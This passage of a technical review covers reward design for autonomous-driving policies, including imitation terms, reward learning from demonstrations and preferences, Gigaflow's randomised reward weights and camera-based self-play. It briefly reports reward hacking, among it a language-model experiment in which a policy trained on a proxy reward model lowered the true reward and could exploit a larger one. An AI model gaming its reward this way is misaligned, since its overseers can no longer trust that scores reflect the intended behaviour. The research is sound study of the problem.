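Copying people can also teach a car conventions that a reward leaves out. Sisask and colleagues trained simulated drivers without human data, then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Such drivers can coordinate with each other, but a person on the side road would not expect a car on the main road to give way.

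Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address this with 30 minutes of recorded human driving, about 1/2,500 of what comparable imitation methods use. They reward little more than reaching the goal safely, and add a training term that pulls the policy towards the human examples. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers not seen in training. Because the reward already favours reaching the goal, this method relies less on imitation to get the car moving than Lu and colleagues' method does.

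Recorded drives can also give away the correct behavior. Charraut and colleagues warn against using the end of a human driver's recorded path as the car's target. If the driver stopped at a red light, the target lies just before the light, and the car can stop correctly without learning to respond to the light. They instead give the car routes that continue through the junction.

The main objection to staying near human behaviour is that it limits improvement. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a driving simulator, argues that an imitation term ties a policy to the recorded demonstrations instead of letting it explore beyond them. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the size of this effect varies widely. In their pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, a far smaller share than in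 their traffic simulation. A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also rule out good strategies that the base policy rarely uses.

### Learning the reward from people

If people recognise good driving but can't write a formula for it, an algorithm might infer the formula from what they do or prefer. Knox and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which demonstrated drives score well. Traditionally, the designers choose the attributes and the algorithm learns only their weights, so the choice of attributes can still cause failures. If the attributes include standing at a junction but not the colour of the light, the learned reward will be the same for waiting at a red light as for waiting at a green one.

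In a related approach, *SPACeR* (2025) trains simulated cars together, using a large model trained on recorded traffic to reward human-like behaviour. It reports results competitive with the best imitation methods. Such a reward may not prevent needless waiting alone. At ten steps per second, a person who waits 30 seconds at a red light stands still for 300 steps and pulls away on one, so a model that misreads the light could rate standing still as very human-like.

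Another method asks people which of two drives they prefer. A common model assumes that the chance of preferring drive A to drive B depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

The algorithm adjusts the reward until these probabilities match people's answers. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a parked car to one that crashes, and 9 in 10 prefer a car that arrives to a parked one. With the parked car at 0, the crash gets a return of −ln 99 = −4.6 and the arrival gets ln 9 = 2.2. The indifference point is then

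$$p = \frac{0 + 4.6}{2.2 + 4.6} = 0.68$$

The learned reward ranks the three drives correctly, but it scores driving above parking even for a car that crashes on almost one trip in three. If 999 people in 1,000 preferred the parked car to the crash, driving would still score higher whenever the car completed more than 76 per cent of its trips without crashing. The answers measure how widely people agree, not how much worse they think a crash is. Designers could ask about risk directly, for example by having people compare 1,000 trips that include one crash with no trips at all.

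The third method, inverse reward design, treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. Suppose somebody wrote a reward for average speed while thinking of a ring road with no ramps. A reward for short journeys would have produced similar driving there, so the algorithm treats both as possible goals. On a road with a ramp, the two rewards score blocking the ramp differently, and a car programmed to be cautious avoids actions that score very badly under either one. This caution could keep the car parked if every way of driving scores badly under some possible goal.

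All three methods share the problem of how to evaluate the learned reward. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to do this without already knowing the true objective, and they consider blind trust unacceptable in driving. They suggest using their eight checks as a partial test. As in the example above, designers can also calculate the returns of parked, crashed and completed drives under a learned reward.

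Learned rewards can be hacked. In a test with a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, but adding a penalty for departing from the base policy raised it to 16.94. They didn't train on the larger model for comparison, because they found that a policy trained on it for long enough could exploit it too.

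Knox and colleagues also suggest valuing every outcome in money, based on what people will pay for it. Governments already do this for small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. By that standard, if death were the only risk, a trip worth 20 dollars to its passenger would justify up to a one in 580,000 chance of a death. A car could then decide when to stay parked, although designers would still have to put a price on fear, delay and harm to people outside the car.

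### Choosing the weights after training

Designers can also train one policy under many different weightings and choose a weighting later. Knox and colleagues note that this suits costs that change, such as the price of fuel. Designers still have to choose the weights, and the same checks apply to that choice.

The largest driving example is Gigaflow, a simulator built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. It trains a policy by self-play, in which copies of that policy control all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each copy gains reward for reaching its waypoints and destination, moving forward, and keeping to its lane and direction. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh movements and reversing, and a little for each time step. Every driver receives its own random reward weights as an input, so one policy learns both cautious and aggressive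 driving. The Tartu simulation followed this design.

Gigaflow switches off its penalty for elapsed time while a car is stationary, which makes drivers more willing to wait at lights. The reward for moving forward helps traffic avoid gridlock, according to the researchers. Up to 10 per cent of drivers brake sharply at random moments, so the others learn to cope with cars that stop without warning or don't move at a green light.

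Gigaflow also limits red lights to 10 seconds in training. With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a reward for arriving loses 3 per cent of its value during a 10-second wait and 18 per cent during a 60-second one. If the penalty for running a red light were a tenth of the arrival reward, an agent would therefore wait at the short light but run the long one. The researchers report that policies trained with short lights also wait at much longer ones.

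#### Halting offenders in place

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, adapted this reward to train a policy that drives from camera images. A teacher policy learns by self-play from exact positions in the simulator, and a second policy then learns to copy the teacher from images. The table shows the main ranges for the randomized values and the "careful driver" setting that the researchers chose to use after training.

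| Event | Range in training | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +1 |
| Collision at v metres per second | −(0 to 3) − 0.1v | −3 − 0.1v |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −3 |
| Running a red light | −(0 to 1) | −1 |
| Harsh acceleration, per limit exceeded | −(0 to 0.05) | −0.05 |
| Speeding, each step | −(0 to 1) | 0 |

A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is. Its episode continues and it still receives observations, but it can no longer reach its goal. The other cars get practice at passing stationary vehicles. Ending the episode would prevent any later penalties, but a halted car still receives whatever the reward formula gives a stationary car, such as a small penalty for being off centre.

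Under the published formula, a car that stands still in the middle of its lane for a whole 20-second episode earns less than 0.01 points, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal. Rowe and colleagues describe their small time penalty as a deterrent to stalling, but it cannot deter stalling because the formula applies it only to cars that are moving or accelerating.

If we ignore the smallest terms and assume that a crash happens at 10 metres per second, a driver with collision weight α gets 1 for arriving, −(α + 1) for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Driving scores higher on average than staying parked when the chance of success exceeds (α + 1)/(α + 2). This threshold is 50 per cent for the most reckless drivers and 80 per cent for the careful ones, so even a careful driver scores better by driving when nearly one attempt in five ends in a crash.

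#### How well the policies drive

A policy can drive far more safely than its reward requires. In a simulation where every driver was a copy of Gigaflow's policy with safety-focused weights, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. However, traffic made up entirely of cautious copies is much easier to drive in than real traffic.

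The recipe is also hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues used rewards similar to Gigaflow's, but with networks about a tenth of the size and far less driving experience. They reached Driving Scores of 17 to 30 on three CARLA benchmarks, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their cars got blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. Some met an oncoming car while overtaking, and both cars braked and waited forever. Others stopped midway through tight turns that they had room to complete, perhaps because they had not trained on CARLA's maps.

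The camera-based self-play policy of Rowe and colleagues scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a simulator built from real street scenes, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. In the hardest scenarios, where other cars try to cause collisions, it scored only 21.6 against 32.5. It gave way to those cars and often got stuck, while the other policy tended to drive fast enough to escape them. Its caution also had a clear benefit, since its collisions over the whole test happened at 1.95 metres per second on average, compared with 5.27 for the other policy.

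It is harder to tell how much the reward design contributed, because Rowe and colleagues compared training methods under the same reward. A simpler version of their network scored 33.2 with self-play, 30.1 when it controlled only one car, and 18.6 when it copied the teacher's recorded drives. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car, even though its self-play policies received twice as many updates.

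Sisask and colleagues give the most direct evidence that the weights matter. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, should appear in about 19 per cent of pairs of cars, but they were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. Raising the weight for leaving the road made drivers better at avoiding the road edge only up to about 0.25.

Designers also cannot increase a weight that was never part of training. Sisask and colleagues included no reward for obeying stop signs because their map did not distinguish them from yield signs. In CARLA, their cars stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. Of 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 62 per cent occurred with nobody to give way to, and 14 per cent created a dangerous situation.
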